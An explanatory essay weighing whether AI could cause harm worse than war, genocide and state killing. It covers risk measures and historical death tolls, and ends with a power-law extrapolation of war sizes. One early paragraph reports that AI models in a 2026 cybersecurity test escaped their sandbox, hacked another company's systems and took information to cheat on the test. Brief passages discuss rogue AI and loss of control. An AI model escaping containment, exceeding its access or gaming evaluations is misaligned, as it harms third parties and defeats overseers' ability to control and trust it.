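# Whether AI Could Cause Worse Harm Than Human Violence Has, and How to Compare the Two

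## What is being compared, and how harm is measured

People have killed one another in very large numbers through war, genocide and state repression, and since 1945 some governments have held weapons that could kill far more. Some of the scientists and executives who build artificial intelligence (AI) argue that it could do harm on the same scale or a larger one. The evidence for testing that claim ranges from death counts to laboratory experiments and forecasts. The terms also need careful definition, because people who argue about whether AI is worse than war or the atomic bomb are often comparing different quantities.

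The best-known comparison is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. The signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Read strictly, the sentence is about priorities, so a person could sign it without thinking that AI would kill as many people as a nuclear war, or that it was as likely to. The headline of the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made a stronger claim, describing the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

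One reply came about five weeks later from Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher who directs the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* (2023), an essay that Fortune republished from The Conversation. He judged AI "not in the same league" as the other two dangers. He noted that COVID-19 had killed almost 7 million people and that the atomic bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki had probably killed more than 200,000 in 1945, while AI was "simply nowhere near gaining the ability to do this kind of damage". He argued that existing applications carried out specific tasks, could not set goals and plan the steps towards them, and had no independent access to enough critical infrastructure.

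Part of that is now out of date. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, writes in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that the models exploited an unknown software flaw, gained wider privileges and took information that helped them cheat on the test. So AI systems can now plan and carry out a series of harmful steps that nobody asked for, though breaking into a company's servers is still very far from killing 200,000 people.

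The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's warning were concerned with "advanced, future AI systems", while Eisikovits was judging the systems of 2023, so they were not quite disagreeing about the same thing. He also listed the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 among the harms of nuclear weapons because it brought the world to the brink of annihilation, though the annihilation never happened. If possible wars count for nuclear weapons, possible disasters have to count for AI too, so AI's present abilities cannot settle the matter. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* objects instead that extinction by a rogue AI is "extremely unlikely" because a superintelligent system would face many physical limits and researchers would have many chances to intervene. This objection is about probability, so someone could accept it in full and still think that AI's worst case is larger than anything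 in history.

### Three roles for AI

AI could be involved in mass killing as a tool of individuals or small groups, as a tool of states, or as an actor in its own right.

The human counterpart of a small group with AI is a terrorist cell or a lone killer. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) opens its discussion of malicious use with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 to bring about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. The fear is that AI could give such a group the expertise it lacks, so that the harm it causes comes closer to the harm it intends.

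Harm that states do with AI is compared with war, genocide and the killing of civilians by governments. A state that uses AI to pick targets, guide weapons or watch its population has the same motives as a state without it, and usually has an army and a police force already. AI might change how fast the state can do these things, how much they cost and how many people's cooperation the government needs.

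The nearest human equivalent of an AI that acts for itself is a perpetrator, such as a conqueror or a regime that decides to kill, rather than a tool. Loss of control means harm by AI systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend and cannot stop. This worry applies mainly to AI agents, which use software tools to take actions over many steps with little human direction. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) judged in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for scenarios in which AI operates outside anyone's control, though they were improving in relevant areas. There is therefore no record of AI perpetrators to compare with the historical record of human ones.

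Other writers divide the field in similar ways. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) separates misuse by small actors, misuse by large actors and "autonomy risks", in which AI systems develop unpredictable or misaligned goals. Hendrycks and colleagues use four categories: malicious use, rogue AIs, competitive races between nations or companies, and accidents inside organisations. Races and accidents describe how a disaster might happen more than who would do the killing. A race between two countries, for example, could lead a general to trust an unreliable weapon, or a company to release a system it cannot control.

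Sorting harm by role also prevents double counting. When a government uses AI to kill people in a war, the deaths count as both human violence and AI harm, so it makes little sense to ask which was worse. For misuse, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm, the sensible comparison is between people with AI and people without it. Only an AI that acts on its own would be a new perpetrator whose toll could be compared with that of humans. The roles can still mix. CSIS points out that a model can be dangerous even when it obeys its user perfectly, and that a disobedient one may do little damage.

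### How to measure the harm

The simplest measure of harm is the number of deaths. It gives every life the same weight, and historians can at least estimate it for most large events. But it leaves out a good deal, including the mental health crisis, supply shortages, inflation and decades of Cold War anxiety in Eisikovits's account of COVID-19 and the bomb.

The share of the world population killed by an event measures how hard it hit humanity as a whole. Hendrycks and colleagues put the Black Death at 200 million deaths, which they call equivalent to four billion today, or about half of everyone alive. A war today that killed 400 million people would kill twice as many people as the Black Death but only about a tenth as large a share of humanity. Share also provides a threshold for the word *catastrophe*, which means an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about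 800 million people today. Writers on AI often use the word more loosely.

Deaths per day measures how fast people are killed, which matters because rescue, surrender and medicine all take time. Ranking harms by speed can reverse their ranking by total deaths. On Eisikovits's figures, COVID-19 killed about 35 times as many people as the two atomic bombs. Averaged over the three and a half years to July 2023, its toll is roughly 5,500 deaths a day. If only a tenth of the bombs' 200,000 victims died on the two days of the attacks, the bombs killed 10,000 people a day on those days, more than COVID-19. The ranking also depends on the period used, so a rate of killing is incomplete without its period. Averaged from 6 August to the end of 1945, the bombs killed about 1,350 people a day, fewer than COVID-19.

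Recovery is either possible or not, so it cannot go on the same scale as the number of deaths. Hendrycks and colleagues call a catastrophe existential if humanity could not recover from it. The plainest case is extinction, in which all humans die, or so many that the species cannot come back. A permanent dystopia would also qualify on their definition, though it might involve fewer deaths than an ordinary war. It would then rank low by total deaths but near the top by irreversibility. Counting deaths cannot resolve the moral dispute over whether an irreversible loss is worse in kind than any finite number of deaths.

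### Worst case, expected deaths and marginal risk

Each measure applies to an actual or imagined event. Comparing future dangers also requires their probabilities. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from looking at severity alone.

The *worst case* is the largest harm that an actor or technology could plausibly cause, however unlikely. *Expected deaths* are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Suppose the only plausible disaster would kill one million people and, without AI, has a 0.2% chance of happening in any year. Expected deaths are 0.002 × 1,000,000 = 2,000 a year. Now suppose that AI makes the disaster easier to bring about, raising the yearly chance to 0.3%. Expected deaths rise to 3,000 a year, but the worst case is still one million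 deaths.

The reverse can also happen. AI could leave the chance of the old disaster at 0.2% but add a new disaster that would kill 100 million people and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year. The worst case would then be a hundred times larger, but expected deaths would rise by only 100 a year.

| Toy world | Possible disasters and yearly chance | Expected deaths per year | Worst case |
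|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 million deaths at 0.2% | 2,000 | 1 million |
| AI makes the old disaster likelier | 1 million deaths at 0.3% | 3,000 | 1 million |
| AI adds a larger disaster | 1 million deaths at 0.2%, 100 million at 0.0001% | 2,100 | 100 million |
| AI adds extinction | 1 million deaths at 0.2%, 8 billion at 0.0001% | 10,000 | 8 billion |

The figures are invented, but both mechanisms appear in real arguments. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that about 30,000 people today have the skills to make a dangerous pathogen. They argue that AI assistants could greatly increase that number, and that the chance of an engineered pandemic grows in proportion to it. This argument is about probability, and it depends on the assumption that the newcomers would be as likely to attack, and as able to get materials, as those who have the skills now. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that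 AI could help design pathogens deadlier and more transmissible than any known, which is a claim about the worst case.

Expected deaths are an average that almost no year resembles. In most years of the toy world nobody dies, and in a rare year a million people do. The rise from 0.2% to 0.3% a year is perhaps easier to picture over a century, where it takes the chance of at least one such disaster from about 18% to about 26%. A more serious difficulty is that extinction by AI has never happened, so its probability rests on models and judgement, whereas wars have happened often enough for statisticians to study their frequency. In the last row of the table, a tenfold error in that probability changes the 8,000 expected deaths from extinction to 80,000 or to 800.

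*Marginal risk* is the risk with AI minus the risk without it, all else equal. In the toy world where AI makes the old disaster more likely, the marginal risk is 1,000 expected deaths a year. The other 2,000 would be expected in the *baseline*, the situation without the AI system in question. It is easy to forget the baseline when a chatbot produces something alarming. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a paper on models that anyone can download and modify, gives the example of language models that generate accurate information about pathogens capable of causing pandemics. Much of that information was already on the internet, and to that extent the models added no risk.

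The same paper sets out a six-step procedure for estimating marginal risk. An analyst names the attacker and the method, estimates the existing risk, identifies existing defences, looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study need not be wrong, but it cannot show by itself that risk has gone up. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with a baseline.

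Two reasonable baselines can give very different estimates of the harm AI adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI and estimates how much risk is added when all of them use it fully. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk against "existing models or other technologies", so a new AI model is compared with last year's. Suppose that ten models come out one after another and each raises the yearly chance of the million-death disaster by 0.01 percentage points over the one before. Every developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of 100 expected deaths a year, but after the tenth release the total is 1,000. The previous model may be the right baseline for a company deciding on one release, but measuring how AI as a whole affects the world's level of violence requires a comparison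 with a world without AI.

Marginal risk also depends on who uses the system. CSIS compares an actor's existing money, materials, skills and staff to a ladder, and the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor to a gate. AI can add rungs to the ladder. A novice with a good explanation of uranium enrichment still has no centrifuges, whereas a state with a civilian nuclear industry may lack only what AI can supply. How difficult a harm is to cause is separate from how many people it would kill.

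*Uplift*, or how much AI increases a person's ability to complete a harmful task, is therefore only one part of marginal risk. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the US standards agency, notes that serious harm usually requires a chain of tasks, and that AI helps with only some of them. A large uplift on a task that wasn't holding attackers back changes the risk little. Marginal risk can be negative if AI helps defenders more than attackers, for example in patching software or detecting an outbreak.

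Subtracting the baseline is simpler for an AI that acts on its own, because a world without AI has no danger from rogue AI. The baseline for that harm is zero, so AI adds all of the risk. This partly explains why people who worry mostly about loss of control and people who worry mostly about misuse can talk past each other. An analyst of misuse can argue that determined killers already had other means, but that argument doesn't apply when the perpetrator is an AI that would not otherwise exist.

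This leaves two questions. The first is whether AI's worst case exceeds the worst that people have done. A fair comparison would also apply a stricter test, whether it exceeds the worst that people could already do with the nuclear and biological weapons available to them. The second question is how much risk AI adds to an already violent world. Answering yes to the first would not settle the second, and AI could add a great many expected deaths without ever exceeding the worst of the past.

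## The historical record of war, genocide and state killing

Which atrocity AI would have to exceed depends on the measure. The Second World War caused the most deaths. One of two periods of civil war in China, in the third and eighth centuries, may have killed the largest share of humanity, though the figures for both are doubtful. The main candidates for the fastest killing are the German murder of Jews in 1942 and the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Estimates for a single event can differ by tens of millions of deaths, and in the oldest cases perhaps by a factor of ten.

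### The largest totals

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 episodes of violence between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 victims. Most are wars, but the paper also includes the killing of citizens under Stalin and Mao. Where historians disagree, it gives low, middle and high estimates. The shares below are the paper's death tolls divided by its figures for world population at the time, and the last column applies the middle share to the 8 billion people alive today.

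| War | Deaths in millions (low / middle / high) | Share of humanity (low / middle / high) | Middle share applied to today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 48 / 73 / 85 | 2.1% / 3.2% / 3.7% | 250 million |
| First World War, 1914–1918 | 15 / 15 / 18 | 0.8% / 0.9% / 1.0% | 70 million |
| An Lushan rebellion, 755–763 | 8 / 13 / 36 | 3.3% / 5.4% / 15% | 430 million |
| Three Kingdoms, 220–280 | 36 / 38 / 40 | 18% / 19% / 20% | 1.5 billion |

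The low and high estimates of deaths in the Second World War differ by 37 million, more than twice the middle estimate for the First World War. Such gaps arise partly because historians disagree about what counts as a war death. Some totals, such as the one for the Roman siege of Jerusalem, include people who starved, while others count only soldiers who died from direct violence. The two sides in a war may also count differently. The French army and the rebels both gave estimates for Algeria's war of independence, but according to Cirillo and Taleb, no one has obtained one scientifically.

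The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China may have been on the scale of the Second World War. Naked Capitalism's *Stationary Bandits, State Capacity, and the Malthusian Transition* (2018) describes it as the deadliest civil war in history and cites an estimate of 70 million casualties. This is a single estimate, but it is close to the middle figure for the world war.

The largest toll outside war in this comparison is the famine of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to collectivise farming and rapidly industrialise China. Rudolph Rummel, an American political scientist who spent much of his career counting the victims of governments, estimated on the University of Hawaii's *20th Century Democide* page that 38 million people died between 1958 and 1962. That is about half the mid-range estimate of the death toll of the Second World War. Whether the famine deaths should be counted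 as killings is disputed.

### Share of humanity and the lost tax registers

In 755 An Lushan, a general, rebelled against China's Tang dynasty, and the war lasted eight years. The China Project's *The end of China's golden age* notes that if the war killed 36 million people, the highest of the usual estimates, about one-sixth of everyone alive died. The psychologist Steven Pinker used that estimate in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* to rank the rebellion as the worst conflict in history relative to population. Scaled to the mid-twentieth-century population, his figure was 429 million deaths, according to the South China Morning Post's *To history, today's violence is a speck*.

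The famous death toll seems to rest on tax registers. The blog post *Steven Pinker and An Lushan Revolt* (2011) quotes the military historian David Graff, who reports that the number of registered households fell from about nine million in 755 to less than two million in 760. Graff's point is that the Tang court had lost the ability to enrol and tax most of its peasants. If a household had five members, the drop amounts to more than 35 million people, which is very near that toll. But a family could drop off the register because its members had died or because no official came to count them. Cirillo and Taleb use 13 million as their middle estimate and add that the real number could be ten times smaller. At 1.3 million deaths, the rebellion would have killed about 0.5% of humanity, a smaller share than the First World War did.

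Cirillo and Taleb treat the Three Kingdoms wars, which followed the break-up of the Han empire, as the armed conflict that killed the largest share of humanity, at 19%. Their range of 36 to 40 million deaths is oddly narrow, since historians can hardly know the third century better than they know the 1940s. Writers often repeat casualty figures that trace back to one vague source, so a narrow range may mean only that they copied the same number. The objection about tax registers probably applies here too, since the state that kept the registers had collapsed.

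Differences in duration also distort the comparison. Cirillo and Taleb warn that labels such as "the Mongol invasions" or "the Hundred Years' War" combine many separate conflicts, which makes the wars of the distant past look larger than they were. Their table dates the Three Kingdoms wars to 220–280, while their text gives 184 as the start. Even over the shorter period, the middle estimate of the toll comes to about 0.3% of humanity a year, compared with about 0.5% for the Second World War. The Second World War was therefore more intense even relative to population, and it looks smaller in the table only because it ended after six years.

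None of these wars was a catastrophe in the strict sense of killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The An Lushan rebellion comes closest. On the highest estimate, which has the weakest support, it would have killed a little over 9% in five years if the deaths were spread evenly over eight. The Second World War, the best documented of the very large events, killed about a third of that 10% in six years.

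Some wars are missing from the list, including every conflict in the Americas before Europeans arrived. Cirillo and Taleb doubt that historians of Europe, Asia and Africa have overlooked any war with a million or more dead, so the missing wars probably do not include one deadlier than any on the list.

### The fastest killing

*Quantifying the Holocaust* (Stone, 2019) measures the pace of Operation Reinhard, the campaign in which Nazi Germany murdered some 1.7 million Jews from occupied Poland, most of them in gas chambers at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka. The perpetrators destroyed nearly all their records, but the Israeli historian Yitzhak Arad compiled data on 480 deportation trains from 393 Polish towns and ghettos, including the number of people on each train and the camp it went to (Live Science, *1.32 Million Jews Were Killed in Just Three Months During the Holocaust*). The guards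 murdered almost everyone within hours of arrival, so the number of passengers on a given day is a good estimate of the number of deaths.

Stone found that the killing was far more concentrated in time than annual totals had suggested. In the 100 days from 27 July to 4 November 1942, the Germans murdered about 1.47 million Jews, an average of 14,700 a day. Roughly a million of them died in the three Reinhard camps, shooting squads killed about 301,000 more, and about 91,000 died at Auschwitz. In Scientific American's *A Biologist Reconstructs the Grotesque Efficiency of the Nazis’ Killing Machine*, Stone recounts that trains sometimes brought 10,000 people to Treblinka in a day.

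Stone disputed the common claim that the Rwandan genocide was three to five times faster than the Holocaust. In Rwanda, from April to July 1994, the government, its soldiers and militias, and many civilians from the Hutu majority set out to exterminate the Tutsi minority. Stone used a toll of 800,000 in 100 days, or 8,000 deaths a day, which is a little over half his figure for Poland.

The Rwandan number is the less certain of the two. McDoom (2020), in *Contested Counting*, estimated that between 491,000 and 522,000 Tutsi died, or 4,700 to 5,000 a day. A Rwandan government census of the victims counted 1,074,017. Any estimate depends on how many Tutsi lived in Rwanda before the genocide and how many survived, and both numbers are uncertain. The 1991 census put Tutsi at 8.4% of the population, but some Tutsi had reason to register as Hutu to escape discrimination. McDoom compared the census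 with local registers in one prefecture and found that it had undercounted Tutsi by about 14%. Verpoorten (2014), in *Rwanda*, started from about 812,000 Tutsi and subtracted either 300,000 or 150,000 survivors, which gives 512,000 or 662,000 dead. Some claimed local tolls are clearly impossible, such as one mentioned by Human Rights Watch of 35,000 deaths in a church with room for about 3,000.

Deaths per day can also be higher simply because the targeted group is larger, since a group of 800,000 people cannot lose 1.5 million. Tammes (2022), in *An Epidemiological Perspective on the Investigation of Genocide*, therefore calculated deaths relative to the number of people still alive and at risk in each month. By that measure the killing was faster in Rwanda, with 396 deaths per 1,000 people per month, against 223 in Poland and the neighbouring killing areas from August to October 1942. Tammes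 used a high estimate of deaths in Rwanda, in which only 14% of Tutsi survived. Verpoorten's figures put survival between 18% and 37%, which would lower the Rwandan rate. But Stone's data covered only Jews who died, and adding survivors would lower the Holocaust rate as well, so the Rwandan rate would probably still be higher.

The historian Christopher Browning told Live Science that the Holocaust, averaged over its four main years, was slower than the Rwandan genocide, but that its peak was faster than Rwanda's. The Second World War as a whole killed more people a day than either genocide, about 33,000 on the middle estimate, averaged over six years. Those deaths resulted from fighting between many armies on several continents, and from hunger and disease. In the Holocaust, one state killed 14,700 mostly unarmed people a day in 1942, the highest sustained rate in this comparison for that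 kind of killing.

### Rummel's count of democide and its critics

Rummel coined the word *democide* for the killing of people by governments outside combat. His definition covers genocide, massacres, deaths in forced-labour camps, indiscriminate bombing of cities, and famines that a government causes or knowingly ignores. He also counted killings by rebels who controlled territory. He excluded soldiers who die fighting and civilians who die in attacks aimed mainly at military targets.

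*20th Century Democide*, the opening chapter of Rummel's 1994 book *Death by Government*, estimates that governments killed almost 170 million people outside combat from 1900 to 1987, more than four times the roughly 38.5 million who died in battle. Rummel collected more than 8,100 estimates from over a thousand sources, covering 219 regimes and groups. He worked out a low, a high and a cautious middle figure for each, then added up the middle figures to get his total. He thought the true number could conceivably be near 360 million.

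He later put the total for the whole century at 174 million, then raised it to 262 million by adding 38 million for the Great Leap famine, which he had previously counted as zero, and 50 million for deaths under colonial rule, which he had previously put at 870,000. These two additions make up a third of the final total.

Barbara Harff, a political scientist who has long studied genocide, reviewed Rummel's book critically in the 1990s and returned to it two decades later. She objected mainly that his numbers were "almost always" skewed towards the highest guesses. She also argued that separate counts of genocide, ethnic war and state terrorism would have been more useful than a single category. She thought his theory, in which unchecked power causes mass killing, was too simple, because many authoritarian governments never kill on that scale.

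Estimates of death tolls can differ widely even for a recent and notorious case such as Cambodia. Rummel held that the Khmer Rouge killed over 31% of the population in less than four years, which would be about 2.2 million of some 7 million people. Harff first used estimates of 1.9 to 3 million, but after reading a CIA demographic study she lowered her figure to match its 1.2 to 1.3 million, or about 18% of the population.

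She also defends much of his work. Perpetrators rarely keep honest records, colonial governments in Africa and Asia often recorded few births or deaths, and Rummel reported the range of estimates for each case. His broad concept also avoids some arbitrary exclusions. A strict count of the Holocaust as genocide covers about 5.5 million people, by Harff's figures, and leaves out the Soviet prisoners of war whom Germany starved. Some scholars denied that the Cambodian killings were genocide because the killers and victims belonged to the same ethnic group.

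The famine in China is the hardest case because whether its deaths count as killing depends on what Mao's government intended. Governments have used hunger to kill. *Starvation Genocide and the Triumph of Raphael Lemkin* describes starvation as official Nazi policy and cites a field marshal who in 1943 recommended "organized underfeeding" as better than machine guns for destroying the inhabitants of enemy countries. Few people would object to counting those deaths as murder. Rummel changed his figure for China when he concluded that the deaths there were an intended result of policy. Harff notes that he inferred intent from outcomes and was likely to call a government's action democide if it led inevitably to death. That rule is defensible for assigning blame, but it treats a regime that carries on with a disastrous policy the same as one that sets out to exterminate people.

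Readers who count only deliberate killing can subtract the 38 million, which leaves 224 million. If they also distrust the colonial estimate and subtract it, the total returns to 174 million. Rummel's central finding is more certain than any of these totals. Even if half of the 174 million were an exaggeration, the remaining 87 million would still be more than double his figure for battle deaths.

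Whichever rule one picks has to apply to AI as well. If deaths from a reckless government policy count as state killing, then deaths from an AI system that a company or government recklessly deployed belong in the comparison too. Adding Rummel's total to the toll of the world wars would count the victims of the Holocaust and of city bombing twice.

### What the killing required

Atrocities on this scale took a great deal of organised labour. For Operation Reinhard, the Germans had to empty hundreds of towns and ghettos, hold the inhabitants and move them on the national railway, which kept to a strict schedule. Diepenbroek, Amory and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic and phylogeographic evidence for Jewish Holocaust victims*, note that unlike Auschwitz, which was also a labour camp, the operation's three camps served only for murder. Stone told Live Science that secrecy also made organised resistance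 extremely difficult.

Rwanda had an unusually dense administration, though it had no death camps or railway. The country was divided into 11 prefectures, 145 communes, about 1,500 sectors and some 6,300 cells, the smallest unit. Local officials kept registers of births, deaths and moves, and McDoom observes that they typically knew families personally, so a Tutsi household could hardly pass as Hutu. That knowledge must have made hiding much harder once the same administration turned to killing.

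Estimates of how many people took part in the Rwandan genocide were long guesswork, ranging from tens of thousands to three million. Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, built an estimate from the size of the groups that attacked. He interviewed 210 prisoners in 15 prisons, choosing them at random where he could. All had pleaded guilty and been sentenced, and he reasoned that they had little motive to lie about the size of their group as long as he did not ask for names. On average, an attack involved 22 people from a single cell, a local administrative unit. He judged that genocide had taken place in about 5,852 cells, which gives roughly 129,000 perpetrators (22 × 5,852).

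The figure of 22 people per cell covers only one attack in each cell, and the groups changed from day to day. Straus therefore raised it to between 30 and 35 for the whole genocide, an increase he acknowledged was his own judgement. He also added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen and made a small reduction for areas that saw few attacks. His final estimate was 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators, or 14% to 17% of adult Hutu men.

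Later court records give it some support. Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell (2023), in *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, matched the records of about 1.6 million trials in Rwanda's community courts and found that between 229,000 and 234,000 people had been guilty of violence. Including people guilty only of property crimes, such as looting, raises the number of participants to between 847,000 and 888,000. Other researchers have put the number of violent participants at 400,000 or more, so the number remains unsettled.

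If 200,000 perpetrators killed half a million people, they killed an average of 2.5 each, but the killing was very uneven. The prisoners in Straus's study admitted to an average of 0.7 killings, and many had joined a group without killing anyone. If 180,000 ordinary participants killed at that rate, they killed about 126,000 people, a quarter of the total. Perhaps 20,000 soldiers, militiamen and zealots would have killed the rest, nearly 19 victims each. Prisoners have reason to understate their own killings, so the true division may be less extreme. The court data show less concentration, with 11% of the violent offenders responsible for a quarter of the violent crimes, but these data count crimes rather than deaths.

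A fairly small armed minority may have done most of the killing, but a great many people helped. Only one of Straus's respondents said he had attacked alone. Alison Des Forges, whose history of the genocide Straus cites, thought tens of thousands had joined quickly and easily and hundreds of thousands reluctantly. The organisers killed some Hutu who refused to take part.

Leaders who need this much cooperation may not get it. Rummel thought this was why democracies rarely murder their own citizens, because rival institutions, a free press and officials who leak make such killing hard to organise. Harff thinks concentrated power permits mass killing but is not its root cause. Her counterexample is Sri Lanka, a democracy whose government authorised military squads to hunt down suspected rebels in 1989 and 1990, in a campaign that killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people. Even there, the government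 had to find men for the squads, and it would need fewer if machines could do their work.

### What brought it to an end

The Rwandan genocide ended when the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mainly Tutsi rebel army, won the civil war against the government that had directed the killing. The rebels swore in a new government on 19 July 1994, and the old one fled to Zaire. There were relatively few attacks in communes that the rebels captured early. Germany's defeat likewise ended the Holocaust as a whole.

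Stone found that the 1942 surge of killing in Poland subsided only when hardly any Jews remained in the area. The Germans then closed the camps and tried to remove every trace of them. In Rummel's account, the Turkish killing of the Armenians also ended once the group had been eliminated.

Many regimes stop well short of extermination because they want something from the survivors. An Lushan proclaimed a new dynasty within two months of rebelling, and an emperor needs peasants to tax and conscript. Rummel describes Stalin's famine in Ukraine as a case where violence subdued the survivors and the regime went on ruling them. He also notes that the Soviet Union and communist China killed millions, but only a small percentage of their people in any one year.

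A perpetrator's interest in keeping victims alive does not reliably protect them. The Nazis spared some Jews for forced labour, and Tammes examined whether this improved survival, using data on about 117,000 Jews in the Netherlands. Men survived at higher rates than women until early 1944, perhaps because the camps selected more of them for work, but by the end of the war about 28% of each had survived.

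A state-made famine can also end when the government changes course. Mao's regime was still in power after 1962 and still ruled hundreds of millions of people, so the dying did not stop because the regime was defeated or ran out of victims. The remaining explanations are changes in policy and better harvests.

### A floor for organised violence

The worst events on record show the minimum harm people are capable of, and the best reason to think they could do more is how the killing ended. In Poland, the perpetrators ran out of victims while they still had the capacity to kill more. At 14,700 deaths a day, they would have killed about 5.4 million people in a year, roughly the number of Jews who died in the entire Holocaust. In Rwanda, a rebel army stopped the killers, and more people would have died if it had advanced more slowly.

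The totals also reflect the weapons of their time. Only two cities in the record suffered a nuclear attack, both in the last weeks of the largest war. Even without new weapons, the sizes of these events vary so much that the largest so far is a poor guide to the largest possible. Cirillo and Taleb's statistics address this problem. The record also cannot include an event that killed everyone, because no one would have been left to record it.

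The floor depends on the measure and on how much uncertainty one accepts in the figures. For total deaths, it is around 73 million, and at least 48 million. For share of humanity, it is about 3% if one trusts only modern figures, and up to 19% if one also accepts the Chinese figures.

The perpetrators also killed fewer people than they might have because their aims were limited. They wanted territory, taxes, obedience or the destruction of a particular group, and most of humanity was never a target. A state that used AI to pursue the same aims would still have reasons to stop. But because none of these perpetrators tried to kill everyone, the death tolls don't show how many people an actor with that aim, human or AI, could kill.

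## Extrapolating from past wars to worse ones

The Second World War caused more deaths than any other event in the historical comparison, but a future war could be larger. Statisticians estimate how much larger by studying how the sizes of past wars vary. The *tail* of the distribution, which covers rare and very large events, matters most. In a *fat-tailed* distribution, those events account for much of the total.

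Human height has a thin tail, meaning that extreme heights are very rare. Aaron Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that American heights varied as war deaths do, with the average still about 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone who measured a few thousand of these people would probably miss the giants and get both the average and the maximum badly wrong.

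The pattern behind this example is a *power law*, in which the chance of exceeding a given size falls by a constant factor each time the size grows tenfold. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, found it in the wars of 1820 to 1945. Clauset, a computer scientist, tested it on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that it fitted those with at least 7,061 battle deaths. In his fit, the chance falls by a factor of only about 3.4 for each tenfold increase in size. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) reports similar patterns in deaths from earthquakes and storms.

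The economist Michael Spagat (2017), in *Pinker versus Taleb*, illustrates the difference with a bet. He would stake all his wealth to win £100 that no student taller than three metres will walk into his classroom next year. He would refuse to stake it on there being no new war that kills 10 million people within ten years.

### Cirillo and Taleb's method

Cirillo and Taleb apply extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large events, to their 565 conflicts. They first set aside those below a threshold of 25,000 deaths, which leaves 331. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold follow roughly the same family of curves, so an analyst can study the tail without knowing the shape of the rest of the distribution. The curve fitted to the 331 conflicts has a scale of 90,620 deaths and a shape parameter of 1.4985. A larger shape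 parameter means a fatter tail.

When the shape parameter is 1 or more, the distribution has no finite average. The average death toll of the recorded wars never settles, because sooner or later a much deadlier war raises it again. Cirillo and Taleb resampled their data 100,000 times, and the parameter stayed above 1 in more than 99.5% of the samples. Replacing disputed tolls with random values between the lowest and highest estimates hardly changed it, so the doubtful death tolls of ancient wars do not explain the result.

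But an infinite average is impossible, since no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore cap deaths at 7.2 billion, the world population in 2015. They first scale every war to that population, then convert each toll Y with the formula

φ(Y) = L − H × log((H − Y) / (H − L))

where H is the cap and L is the threshold, now 145,000 scaled deaths. The formula barely changes ordinary wars and stretches tolls near the cap towards infinity. A toll of 73 million becomes 73.4 million and a toll of one billion becomes 1.08 billion, but 7.1 billion becomes about 31 billion. They fit the curve to the converted tolls and then reverse the conversion, which gives a finite average.

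The observed average for conflicts above the threshold is 17.7 million deaths, and the corrected average is 36.9 million, about twice as high. The corrected average is higher because the fitted curve gives some probability to wars far larger than any on record. The factor of two is approximate, since putting the published parameters back into Cirillo and Taleb's formula gives about 30.5 million. Neither average describes a typical war, because on the same fit half of these conflicts kill fewer than about 800,000 people.

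### A worked extrapolation

The uncapped fit to unscaled deaths is simple enough to work through by hand. For a conflict that has already passed 25,000 deaths, the chance that it will kill more than x people is

P(deaths > x) = (1 + 1.4985 × (x − 25,000) / 90,620)^(−1/1.4985)

For 73 million deaths, the middle estimate for the Second World War, the term in brackets is about 1,208. Raising it to the power of −0.667 gives a chance of 0.88%. For one billion deaths, the term is about 16,537 and the chance is 0.15%.

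| Deaths above | Chance for one conflict | Expected number among 331 conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 15% | 50 |
| 10 million | 3.3% | 11 |
| 73 million | 0.88% | 2.9 |
| 1 billion | 0.15% | 0.5 |
| 7.2 billion | 0.04% | 0.1 |

The largest past war is a poor guide to the largest possible one, because a war that breaks the record will probably break it by a wide margin. The fit gives a 63% chance that such a war would kill more than twice as many people as the Second World War, and about a one in five chance that it would kill more than ten times as many.

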